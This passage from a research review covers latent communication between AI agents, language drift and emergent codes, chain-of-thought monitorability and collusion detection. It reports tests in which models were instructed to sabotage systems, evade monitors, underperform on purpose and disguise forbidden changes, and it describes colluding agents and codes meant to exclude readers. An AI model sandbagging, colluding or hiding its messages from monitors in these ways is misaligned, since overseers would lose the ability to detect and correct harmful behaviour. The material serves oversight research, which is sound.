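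On GSM8K, Zhang and Emu found that latent messages about different problems lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 6.2 points, while messages about the right problem restored 5.2 points. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so measuring only the overall effect would have missed both. The receiver did about as well with a latent message it had generated itself, so the useful contents did not have to come from another agent.

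Cache-to-Cache has a similar weakness. Fu and colleagues trained a fuser to combine Qwen3-0.6B's cache with one from a second copy of the same model. Average accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 37.0% for the model alone and 48.0% with a different model as the sender. About 9.5 points of the 11-point gain therefore did not require a different model. The two-copy version also beat receiving text from the other model, which scored 42.6% without comparable training. A fairer test would also train the text agents for their task.

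Interlat does better on this question. When Du and colleagues replaced the hidden states with ones from another task, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks fell from 65.4% to 61.9%, about the same as with no message. Its training rewarded the receiver for distinguishing the right states from the wrong ones.

The sender can also leave out more of a cache when the receiver already has the input. Chen and colleagues passed caches between two copies of Qwen3-4B and set most of the 288 groups of keys and values to zero. When the receiver could read the question, keeping ten groups gave 88.3% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 91.7% for the full cache. When the receiver could not read the question, accuracy stayed low even with 150 groups. Tests with shared inputs are therefore a poor guide to how much a cache can be compressed when it has to convey new information.

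### Reusing caches without losing the text

Passing a cache does not always remove the readable record. Agents in *KVCOMM* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2025) still write their messages in text, and the system only saves the receivers from processing the same text again. Shi and colleagues' system has almost the same name but a different purpose.

A text's cache depends on what comes before it, so when two agents receive the same message after different instructions, the second cannot simply copy the first one's cache. KVCOMM stores examples of how caches changed in earlier contexts. For a new message, it finds similar examples, adjusts the keys for their new positions and estimates the remaining change. If it finds no suitable example, the agent processes the text normally.

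Ye and colleagues could reuse caches in more than 70% of cases across their tests. With five agents, the time an agent needed to process its input fell from about 430 milliseconds to 55. In a test with four agents, reuse reached 95%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by less than 2.5%. Because the system estimates the cache, the receiver's state can differ slightly from the state the logged text would produce. An overseer could recompute a sample of caches from the text and check that the differences are small.

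The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) separates this kind of reuse from latent messages that add meaning. Oversight depends mainly on whether someone with the log and the models could reproduce what the receiver got, and whether the log states what it means. The table applies both criteria to the main methods.

| Method | What the receiver gets | Text that determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues' KVCOMM | Caches of messages written in text | The messages and their context, approximately |
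| Shi and colleagues' KVComm | Selected layers of a document's cache | The document |
| Interlat, full length | Hidden states from a written plan | The plan and the planner's prompt |
| Cache-to-Cache | Two models' caches for one question, combined | The question, which does not state what the sender added |
| CIPHER | Averaged embeddings | None, though the nearest tokens give an approximation |
| Interlat, compressed | Hidden states from unwritten reasoning | None |
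| LatentMAS | Caches of prompts and unwritten reasoning | The prompts for one part, none for the other |

Cache-to-Cache is a borderline case. Anyone with the question and both models can recompute the combined cache. But the sender may have steered the receiver towards an answer, and no text would record that, so being able to reproduce a message is not enough without a log of what it contributed.

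In LatentMAS, no sequence of ordinary tokens would produce the part of the cache that the latent steps create. These steps involve no random choice of tokens, so an investigator with the models and the original prompts could rerun them, but would get the same unreadable numbers. The written record would contain the agents' instructions and the final answer, but no explanation of how the agents got from one to the other.

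A plain-language rule can therefore allow agents to reuse caches, provided they first write the message and the system logs it. The rule needs to exclude hidden states and caches that contain unwritten reasoning, and probably also fused caches like those in Cache-to-Cache. Otherwise, a developer could comply by logging a question while the agents sent the important part of the message as numbers.

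### What plain language costs

The main drawback of plain language in these experiments is that it is slower. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, a text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, compared with 445 for Cache-to-Cache. The sender spent 1,312 milliseconds writing its message, while the receiver needed 32 to process its input. Reusing caches would have saved little time here, because it speeds up reading but not writing. It helps more when many agents have to read the same long documents.

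Some of the delay comes from how much the agents write. The text agents in Zou and colleagues' tests often produced tens of thousands of tokens for a hard mathematics problem, while LatentMAS used fewer than 50 latent steps per agent. The main comparison did not include text agents limited to short messages. Developers could recover some of the lost speed by limiting message length, as long as people can still understand the shortened messages.

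The loss of accuracy from requiring text is much less certain. Latent methods usually scored 0 to 5 points higher than text, with larger gaps in some tests, but weak text baselines and the effects of irrelevant caches probably explain part of this. Liu warns against ranking the methods by their published figures because the models, hardware, input lengths and baselines differ. The best current estimate is that small models lose little accuracy on short tasks when they must use text, provided that the sender has information about what the receiver needs and can quote important material directly.

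This estimate may not apply to the strongest models. Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the questions usually had short, known answers. Stronger models can write better messages, which would reduce the disadvantage of using text, but they may also develop ideas that are harder to put into words, which would increase it. Testing this would require long tasks in which agents hold different information, as well as access to the models' internal states.

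No frontier developer is publicly known to use latent communication between its agents in place of text. Hashim (2026) discusses a reported change to OpenAI's Astra in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, but that change concerns reasoning within a single model. Developers disclose little about their internal systems, so private use is possible. They face fewer technical obstacles than outside researchers because they have access to their models' internal states and can run every agent on the same model. Using one model would remove the need for translators, although a method that relies on training would still need retraining whenever the model changed.

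## How agents' language drifts away from ordinary English

Agents that exchange only text can still become hard to follow, because their wording can gradually depart from ordinary human usage. Researchers call this language drift. Training can cause it by changing the model, but agents can also develop their own terms during a conversation without any change to the model. Developers can check for drift caused by training before they release a model, but agents may develop new terms after they have passed every test.

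### How a training objective can produce drift

Suppose a developer trains an agent to write messages that help another agent complete a task. A simple objective for this training has three terms:

*J* = E[*R*(*m*)] − *λ* E[|*m*|] − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *p*ₕ)

E denotes an average. *R*(*m*) is the task reward that follows message *m*, |*m*| is the number of tokens in the message, and *λ* is the penalty per token. The last term is the KL divergence between *π*, the agent's probability distribution over messages, and *p*ₕ, the distribution of a fixed model trained on human text. *β* sets how heavily the developer penalises this divergence.

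If the receiving agent does not change, the objective is highest when the probability of each message is proportional to

*p*ₕ(*m*) × exp[(*R*(*m*) − *λ*|*m*|)/*β*]

The agent therefore favours messages that are typical of human language and messages with a positive net reward. The smaller *β* is, the more the net reward matters.

For example, suppose an agent can complete the task, for a reward of 1, by sending either an English sentence of 20 tokens or a code of 3 tokens. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, the net reward is 0.80 for the sentence and 0.97 for the code. Suppose also that the human-language model assigns the sentence 22,000 times the probability it assigns the code. The table shows how often the agent would use the code if these were its only options.

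| Weight on human language, *β* | Share of messages in code |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% |
| 0.02 | 18% |
| 0.017 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 99.9% |

Lowering *β* from 0.02 to 0.01 takes the agent from mostly English to almost entirely code. A developer who reduced this penalty in small steps could see little change for a long time, then a sudden switch. As *β* approaches zero, the agent sends whichever message has the highest reward after the deduction for tokens used, however strange it looks to a person.

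Removing the penalty on tokens does not make agents return to English. If *λ* and *β* are both zero, the sentence and the code earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. When both agents are learning, they can also swap the meanings of words without losing reward, as long as both make the same change. Ten words can be matched with ten meanings in 3,628,800 ways, and all of them, including the English one, work equally well for the task.

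The penalty also has a weakness, because it measures how typical a message looks rather than what it means. An agent that consistently writes "red" where it means "blue" receives almost no penalty, since both are common English words.

### Drift through training, from 2017 to 2026

The best-known case of drift comes from a 2017 Facebook experiment, in which Lewis and colleagues trained two chatbots to negotiate over a set of items. The bots learned from human dialogues and then practised with each other. Their reward depended on the deal they reached, not on whether their English was grammatical. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) recounts that their messages turned into repetitive strings that scored well but read like nonsense. According to Baronchelli, the researchers solved this by keeping one bot fixed as a model of human dialogue. The other bot then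 had to write messages its partner could already interpret, so the two could no longer change the meanings of words together.

Agents that start without a human language have even less reason to develop one. Kottur, Moura, Lee and Batra (2017) had agents communicate about the attributes of objects, such as colour and shape, using symbols with no initial meaning. The agents solved the task, but they did not combine symbols the way people combine words until the researchers restricted the vocabulary and one agent's memory. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) concludes that agents develop a code sufficient for the task, and that it is wishful thinking to hope the code will have other desirable properties.

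The survey also describes agents that gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, whereas common words in human languages tend to be short. Longer messages were easier to tell apart, and the agents faced no penalty for length. Drift therefore leads to shorthand only when there is some pressure to be brief, such as a price per token, a deadline or a length limit.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied drift and how to prevent it in a translation game. One agent translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Both could already translate when they began practising together, but their reward depended only on the German, and the English drifted. A penalty for improbable English helped to keep the sentences grammatical. The best results came from combining it with a second constraint, which helped to preserve meaning by tying the English to pictures of what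 it described.

Current models' language also drifts during training. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* discusses Anthropic's observations of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 during long runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. The models sometimes used invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. One sample, apparently about a card puzzle, mixes card symbols, arrows, skulls and a German swear word. The models returned to normal language when they answered people. Belshaw considers the jargon compression rather than a language.

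The sample seems to be from a model's private notes, not a message to another agent. But a habit learned in training can appear in every copy of a model, and agents could carry it into their messages. The models' ability to switch back to ordinary English is encouraging, because a developer might then be able to require plain messages even from a model whose private notes are hard to read.

### Conventions that form without training

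Groups of agents can develop shared terms even if nobody retrains the models. The terms then exist only in what the agents can read, such as the conversation, their memories and shared files. An agent that starts with none of these will not have the terms.

Researchers have studied this process since the 2000s with a model called the naming game. Two agents meet, and one names an object, inventing a word if it does not have one. If the other agent knows the word, both discard all their other words for the object. If it doesn't, it adds the word to its list. After enough meetings, the whole group can come to use one word, although no agent chose it for the others.

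*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes later versions with people and with language models. In the human version, pairs of people earned a reward when they gave a face the same name. One name spread to everyone in well-mixed groups, but different local names could persist in more constrained networks.

A network's shape may therefore affect how many dialects an overseer has to learn. A hub that forwards every message mixes the group thoroughly, which should favour a single vocabulary, while separate clusters of agents may each develop their own. This is inferred from experiments with people, and testing it directly would require comparing agents in both arrangements.

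Simple copying may explain much of how terms spread. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) analyses 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a wiki without being told what to call themselves. They built names such as Sector61ScoutJan12 out of capitalised pieces. Of the 4,128 pieces in these names, only 256 (6%) were new when they appeared. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. Older names mattered much less. In a model that included both, the last 30 names had a coefficient of 0.83 and the 30 before them had one of 0.19.

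When new agents copy terms that others have used recently, terms go in and out of fashion, so a list of a group's terms can quickly become out of date. Overseers can also use this copying to discourage unclear terms. If new agents copy terms in proportion to recent use, a routing hub that replaced half the uses of an unclear term with plain words would roughly halve the number of new agents that adopted it.

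Another possibility is to add agents that always write plainly. *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, reports that in naming games between language models, a small committed group could overturn a name the others had settled on. An attacker could use the same technique to spread a less readable term.

### Readable shorthand in Emergence World

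In experiments in 2026, agents used readable shorthand, ordinary words with local meanings, codes they made on request, and codes meant to exclude readers. The best-known examples of shorthand come from Emergence World, a simulation by the New York company Emergence.

*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) describes the second of Emergence's experiments, in which the company placed ten agents in each of eight simulated towns for 16 days. Seven towns ran on one model each, and the eighth used a mix of models. The agents had more than 120 tools and access to real news, and their weather matched New York's. SmarterArticles adds that they also had a central bank and a reputation system. Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it.

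Within days, researchers could not understand about 55% of the messages in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and more than 40% in the Claude town. The share reached 20% in the DeepSeek town and stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns for almost the whole experiment. The Grok town collapsed on the fourth day. The table shows four of the expressions that researchers could decipher.

| Expression | Meaning | Uses |
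|---|---|---|
| "Ledger remembers" | Others will hold your past actions against you | Nearly 5,000 |
| "Cold read" | A check by someone with no stake in the result | 1,472 |
| "Name-first" | Taking responsibility for a claim by attaching your name to it | 1,065 |
| "Clean null" | A verified absence of a signal, which itself counts as evidence | 863 |

A person can learn this vocabulary fairly easily. One Claude agent described "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which seems like nonsense until the reader knows that "cold hands" are independent reviewers. The agent meant that the paper improved after each of three reviews.

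All four expressions are about trust or checking, perhaps because the agents had reputations to protect. A monitor that treated every unfamiliar term as a sign of misconduct would have flagged agents for reviewing each other's work.

The percentages are weaker evidence than the examples. Emergence ran each town only once, so differences between towns may come from chance events within a group rather than from the models. The figures also depend on the readers, since someone who had learned "cold read" would understand more of the messages. Some messages may not have meant much, because they used technical jargon that, as Baronchelli notes, did not clearly refer to anything. By late September, Emergence had published the simulation's settings and replays but not the full transcripts, so other researchers could not repeat the count.

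Mixing models may reduce slang. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, reports that agents used less of it when different models took part. But the term "cold read" came from the town with mixed models, so mixing them does not prevent shared jargon.

### Ordinary words with local meanings

Readers can see that shorthand is unfamiliar and look it up, but an ordinary word used with a new meaning is harder to notice. Baronchelli and his colleagues followed newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and from Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Most names stayed local, but the few that spread could last. About half of the names that many agents adopted in Moltbook's first fortnight appeared again in April or later.

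The researchers also ran a controlled experiment in which groups of ten agents played a guessing game with six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents in the same group used the same word for an object 63% of the time during the last 20 rounds, compared with 16% for agents in different groups.

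Featureless objects have no natural counterparts across groups, so one group's "red" object might correspond to any of another group's six. The researchers paired the objects in whatever way produced the most agreement between groups, and agreement was still only 16%. An overseer who had learned one group's vocabulary could not have relied on it to understand another group.

The experiment removed every clue that might have favoured a word's usual meaning. In real work, an agent that called a failed server "healthy" would soon cause confusion, so common words probably keep most of their meaning. Terms that describe judgements, such as "tested", "approved" or "safe", are at greater risk because a group can apply them more and more loosely without visibly changing the text.

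### Codes that agents invent under pressure or on request

Time pressure can push agents' language much further from English. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours, falls ill while visiting Earth. One agent plays a stranger who can observe the patient but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. Another plays a doctor who knows the medicine but has to rely on the stranger's descriptions. The patient gets worse as they communicate, so long messages put it at greater risk.

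The agents developed languages that people could not understand, but these languages had rules. The agents built messages from smaller parts, whose meanings contributed to the meaning of the whole, and formed new words by combining existing parts. This lets agents say new things without agreeing on a new code. For a human reader, learning the parts and rules would be more useful than having a list of complete messages.

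Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that agents needed three things to develop a new language: pressure to be efficient, strong models and a "postmortem" stage in which they could agree on conventions. The time pressure plays the role of *λ* in the training objective, although here the models do not change. Agents in real workplaces often face similar conditions, such as deadlines and shared notes on what went well.

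New agents could learn an existing language just from seeing it in use. Only stronger models could create a language, but weaker ones could learn it, so a code can spread to agents that could never have invented it. But an overseer might be able to use a weaker, better-understood model as an interpreter, provided that the model accurately reports what it has learned. Without an interpreter, people may struggle to intervene. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) points out that a person cannot take over an agent's role if the agent's earlier exchanges are unintelligible.

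Strict length limits can also lead models to invent words. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, had one agent describe a picture so that another could pick it out from ten pictures. When GPT-4o had to use a single word, 46% of its words for flags and 64% of its words for arrangements of geometric shapes were new, including "blorple" and "Zylo". When it could use two words, it invented almost none. Qwen2-VL never invented any, even when limited to one word.

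Carmeli and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to invent a concise language. When descriptions were about ten characters long, the receiver chose the right flag 89% of the time with the invented language and 79% with ordinary English. The invented language also did better for photographs, but not consistently for geometric shapes. Receivers that did not know about the language scored about 10 to 15 points lower than informed ones for flags, and 30 to 40 points lower for shapes. The language therefore often helped the agents less than it hurt an outside reader's understanding.

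In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, Pei, Huang and Wang (2026) measured how many tokens such codes can save in harder reasoning tasks. Their system gives a model a few dozen solved problems and prompts it to invent compact symbols and rules for solving others. It tests each code on new problems, selects the answers that are correct and short, and has the model refine the codes that produced them. The best codes pass unchanged into the next round. The system is designed to maximize correct answers within a token budget. No term in this objective rewards human language, so the system behaves as if *β* were zero.

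The codes cut the number of generated tokens by a factor of three to six compared with an ordinary chain of thought, without reducing accuracy. Pei and colleagues tested them on seven sets of problems with several open models. The token count leaves out the description of each code, which the model has to read, although software can store the processed description and reuse it. Ordinary chains of thought are also wordy, so asking for concise English would probably achieve some of the same reduction.

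In this system, every code comes with a written card that lists its symbols, grammar, rules and intended uses. An overseer with the card could decode much of what the models wrote, which makes a documented code less of a problem than undocumented slang. But the card only describes how agents are supposed to use the code, so the overseer would need to compare it with actual messages.

When someone tells them to, agents can also invent codes meant to keep outsiders from understanding their messages, so a plain-language rule should ban both the codes and instructions to create them.

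### Headlines about secret languages

Baronchelli points out that nobody has shown that the agents in Emergence World created an entirely new language or deliberately hid their conversations. The evidence does not support the suggestion of secrecy in Euronews' coverage of them, *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026), or in Fernández de Lis's headline, which has the agents inventing a language "to shut humans out". Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) has a more accurate headline.

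The researchers in the Facebook experiment changed the bots' training because they wanted bots that wrote like people, as SmarterArticles explains. News reports in 2017 wrongly claimed that the company had shut the bots down in fear after they invented a secret language. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, describes similar news accounts about Moltbook, some of which suggested that its agents had asked for an encrypted channel.

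Short quotations can make slang look more mysterious than it is. Fernández de Lis lists "True Kintsugi" among the phrases researchers could not decipher. Downes quotes the complete sentence: "True kintsugi begins with accountability, not poetry". Kintsugi is the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery with gold, so the agent probably meant that repairing trust takes more than fine words.

Messages can defeat oversight even when they are not secret. Emergence's executive chair, Satya Nitta, said that "observability is not the same thing as understandability". The researchers had access to the agents' records but could not follow about half of the messages in some towns. The languages in *GlossoGen* are stronger evidence that text can become unreadable without any wish to hide it, although that game put unusual pressure on the agents to be brief. The coined names in the Hugging Face incident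 show that shorthand can also develop while agents are doing something harmful.

### Keeping messages readable

The simplest countermeasure is to reduce the pressure to be brief. GPT-4o almost stopped inventing words when it was allowed two words instead of one, so a slightly looser limit may be enough. Carmeli and colleagues also cite Vaduguru and colleagues (2025), whose models developed efficient conventions when optimised for both success and message cost. Developers who limit message length to save time should therefore check whether the limit is also changing the language.

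Training an agent with a fixed partner that understands only human language prevents the two from drifting away from that language together. The Facebook experiment is good evidence that developers can do this in practice. The learning agent may still find odd phrases that happen to get the right response from its partner, so developers should read samples or change partners from time to time. A fixed partner also doesn't improve, which could limit what the pair can achieve.

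A drift penalty is easy to add to training and directly discourages codes and strange punctuation. Its weight is hard to choose, because lowering it slightly can cause a sudden switch, as in the earlier example, while setting it high may stop agents from using helpful technical terms. The penalty also does little about ordinary words with local meanings. Lee, Cho and Kiela's second constraint, which tied words to pictures, is a better model for that problem.

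Another option is to test whether a fresh reader understands the message. The reader is an agent or person who has seen none of the earlier conversation and has to answer questions about what the sender means. A developer could include the result in training by scoring each message as

*R*(*m*) − *λ*|*m*| + *γQ*(*m*)

where *Q*(*m*) is the probability that a fresh reader answers correctly, and *γ* is the weight on being understood. In the earlier example, the code earned 0.17 more than the English sentence. If a fresh reader understood the sentence 95% of the time and the code 5% of the time, any *γ* above about 0.19 would make the sentence the better choice. Unlike the drift penalty, this score would fall if an agent used "red" for an object with no colour, because the reader could not tell which object the word referred to.

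The readers have to be new to the group's messages. In *GlossoGen*, newcomers learned the language just by seeing it in use, so a reader that stayed with a group would gradually learn its code and stop noticing the drift. A copy of the sender's model may also guess an abbreviation that a person could not. Using a different model and having people check a sample of its answers would be safer. A hub could run the test on live messages and return any that fail, but testing every message would add a delay.

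Regularly replacing agents is not enough by itself to keep their language close to ordinary English. University of Gothenburg's *AI learns languages in a similar way to humans* describes a colour-naming game in which each new generation of agents learned from the dialogue of the one before. The agents' systems of colour names came to resemble human ones, but such a system can divide up colours as people do and still use words that no person knows. Involving people may work better. Carmeli and colleagues cite experiments by Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) in which games between people and models produced conventions closer to human ones.

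Glossaries work best for shorthand and for codes with stable rules, such as Pei and colleagues' cards. They are less reliable when agents only partly agree on meanings. In Baronchelli's guessing game, a glossary of the most common word for each object would have matched only about 65% to 80% of the words agents used, judging by how often pairs of agents agreed. Overseers should also base a glossary on what agents do after using a term, because agents' definitions may be incomplete or out of date.

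Fixed message formats limit where drift can occur. If a field accepts only "passed", "failed" or "not tested", an agent cannot put a new expression in it. This protection is weaker if agents can change the format. In the towns that Baronchelli studied, agents built 50 tools and made them available by vote, and 29 of those tools were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. The result code CLEAN_NULL also came from an agent. People therefore need to approve new fields and values, and to define what counts as "passed".

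Without a free-text field, agents would be unable to report problems that the designers of a message format had not anticipated. But the language in a free-text field can drift, as it can in any other message. Developers could use fixed fields for information that software acts on, add a short free-text field, and regularly test whether new readers can understand what agents write there.

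## What overseers can learn from reading agents' messages

Readable messages improve safety only if reading them helps an overseer notice harmful behaviour. Four conditions have to hold:

- The record is complete.
- The reader can understand the words.
- The text reflects what drives the agents' behaviour.
- Someone reads it in time to act.

Central routing helps overseers see all of the agents' messages and see them quickly, and a plain-language rule helps overseers understand them. Neither measure ensures that the messages reflect what the agents are trying to do. If each of these four conditions held for 90% of harmful acts, independently of the others, an overseer would have usable evidence of only about 66% of them (0.9⁴).

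Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe a similar series of conditions for monitoring one model's chain of thought. They add that the text must give a monitor information that the model's actions don't. A plain-language rule should be judged by the same test, because overseers would have a record of the agents' commands and file changes even without the rule.

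### How researchers score monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025, introduced a widely used set of tests. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions accurately, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). The agent performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the agent did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types of test:

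- In an intervention test, researchers change the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the agent took.
- In an outcome test, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding task.

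The score combines the detection rate, which is the share of positive cases the monitor flags, with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of negative cases it flags. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, give the formula:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and so does one that flags nothing. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25. One with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate scores 0.855.

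Researchers then let the monitor read only the chain of thought, only the actions and final outputs, or everything. They measure how much the chain of thought helps by comparing the monitor's scores with and without it. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparison of this kind, but use different tasks and metrics, so their figures are hard to compare.

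### What text adds to a record of actions

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought, with or without the actions, did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. If this is also true of messages, a strict limit on message length could remove useful evidence even when the remaining words are clear.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied small models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times, and also found that action-only monitoring was much weaker overall. But the gap depended on the task, and on one test about legal judgments, the larger model's action-only score was above 95%.

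Overseers can sometimes catch cheating from an agent's actions alone. In *A False Average* (2026), a monitor that saw only actions flagged 126 of 127 cheats by three models. Reading an agent's text adds little when a command already reveals the cheat, but is more useful when the actions look normal and the question is why the agent took them, for example whether a hint swayed an answer.

More capable models are not necessarily easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues trained two small models and found only a weak, inconsistent relationship between capability and monitorability. The training data mattered more, and adding exercises in following instructions raised Qwen3-4B's peak score from 0.54 to 0.63. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, had lower chain-of-thought monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most of the lengths tested. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter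 chains of thought, some of them empty, that left out the evidence a monitor needed.

Astra's action-only score was higher than Sol's, but a higher monitorability score can mean that an agent is worse at hiding rather than more open. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and monitors caught Astra more often because it hid them less skilfully.

Chains of thought can leave out important evidence, but monitoring them alongside records of an agent's actions works better than monitoring either alone. OpenAI tested this by instructing Astra to sabotage a simulated version of the company's systems while doing ordinary coding work. Astra often evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought. Monitors that could see its actions did much better, and a specialised monitor with access to both missed almost nothing.

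In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system. When Astra knew that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, it wrote much less, and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor with access to everything still caught every attack.

A monitor that sees the full record can still miss deliberate underperformance or sabotage. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring had the full record but detected almost none of this, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. Text can also mislead a monitor. In one of the sabotage tests, Astra described a forbidden change as a permitted test, and a monitor with the full record accepted the explanation. A separate monitor that sees only the actions might help in such cases, because it would not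 see the explanation.

*astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that monitors with access to both text and actions still work reliably. It also argues that writing can help with a forbidden task without revealing it. For example, a revolutionary whose notebook the police will read can still write down train times in it. Agents could likewise ask each other for ordinary facts useful for a harmful plan.

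### From one model's reasoning to messages between agents

Most of this evidence is about a single model's chain of thought, and messages between agents differ from it in ways that both help and hinder an overseer.

Messages between agents have one advantage over a model's written reasoning as evidence for overseers. A model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, but an agent cannot read another agent's hidden states unless the system passes them on. So if two agents must share information to do something harmful, a complete record of their communication will contain it. OpenAI found a similar effect when it gave Astra secret mathematics problems that required at least 1,000 tokens of output to solve. Astra could solve them during other work, but a monitor with the full record always detected this.

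This advantage shrinks if the agents don't need to share much. Agents running on the same model might arrive at the same plan separately. They may also need less help from one another as they get better at reasoning without writing. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without any chain of thought, Astra had a 50% chance of solving mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

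The other main difference is that models have much more control over a message, which they write for a reader, than over their chain of thought. Overseers value the chain of thought partly because models have found it hard to control. OpenAI tested this by giving models rules for their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rules 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Evidence that a model cannot disguise its private reasoning is therefore little help in judging whether it can mislead in a message.

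Training may widen this difference. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising specific content in a chain of thought can teach a model to hide its intentions while still acting on them. A developer can avoid this by not grading the chain of thought, but it is harder to avoid grading messages, because cooperative training rewards the results they produce.

Researchers can check whether a chain of thought matters by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. They could test a message in a similar way, by having a hub withhold or change it in a simulation and seeing whether the recipient acts differently. If it does, the message influenced the recipient, but the test wouldn't show why the sender wrote it. An overseer doesn't always need to know why, because a text can be monitorable without faithfully describing what caused the behaviour, as *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT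 Monitorability?* (2026) explains.

Measures of readability developed for chain-of-thought apply more easily to agents' messages. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model rate legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. A message between agents can be legible but have poor coverage because it omits background the recipient already knows. The rater can also miss meaning in readable text, for example if it doesn't know that the group has given ordinary words local meanings.

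With groups, a human reviewer also has to work out what happened across the whole system, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out is a burden even when every agent's log is clear. The finding from single-model tests most likely to carry over to groups is that reading the text helps overseers when actions look innocent. The detection rates from those tests would have to be measured again for groups.

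### Detecting collusion

Agents collude when some of them secretly work together towards a result their operator has not approved. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of detecting this. The first has a language model read the transcript. The second uses probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns in the agents' hidden states.

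Rose and colleagues trained the probes on discussions in committees of four agents, two of which had secret instructions to steer the vote. They then tested the probes in new settings, including a card game in which two agents passed hidden signals. Claude Sonnet read the card game transcripts and caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs, even when given examples from the committees. For each of four open models, the best probe method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

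The probes did worse on a varied set of other tasks, such as sabotaging code reviews. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that earlier tests made detection look easier than it is. In their experiments, committees of three to eight agents discussed a choice in public for four rounds and then voted. In 1,000 runs, one or more agents had secret instructions to push for the worse option, and colluders with partners shared a private channel that the monitors could not read. Mohsin and Rahman found that when the record included the vote, as it had in some tests of earlier monitors, a rule that only looked for votes for the worse option reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it could detect nothing before the vote.

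The experiment also included agents that received the same instructions but refused to collude. The published probe method did not distinguish these agents from colluders (AUROC 0.46). The table shows how many collusion attempts each monitor detected before the vote, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Monitor | What it reads | Attempts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that tracks which option each agent argues for | Public messages | 5% |
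| Language model (Qwen3-14B) | Public messages | 10% |
| Classifier trained on words and word pairs | Public messages | 20% |
| Language model (Mistral-Small-24B) | Public messages | 25% |
| Probe trained with the published method | Hidden states | 6% |
| Probe trained on agents free to join or refuse, with honest agents as further examples | Hidden states | 45% |
| Probe trained on colluders, refusers and honest agents | Hidden states | 86% |

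The 86% is less impressive than it looks because this probe had mostly learned to detect the secret instructions rather than the decision to follow them. When Mohsin and Rahman removed those instructions from the agents' context, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Such a probe could still be useful if an attacker had given an agent instructions that the overseer could not see.

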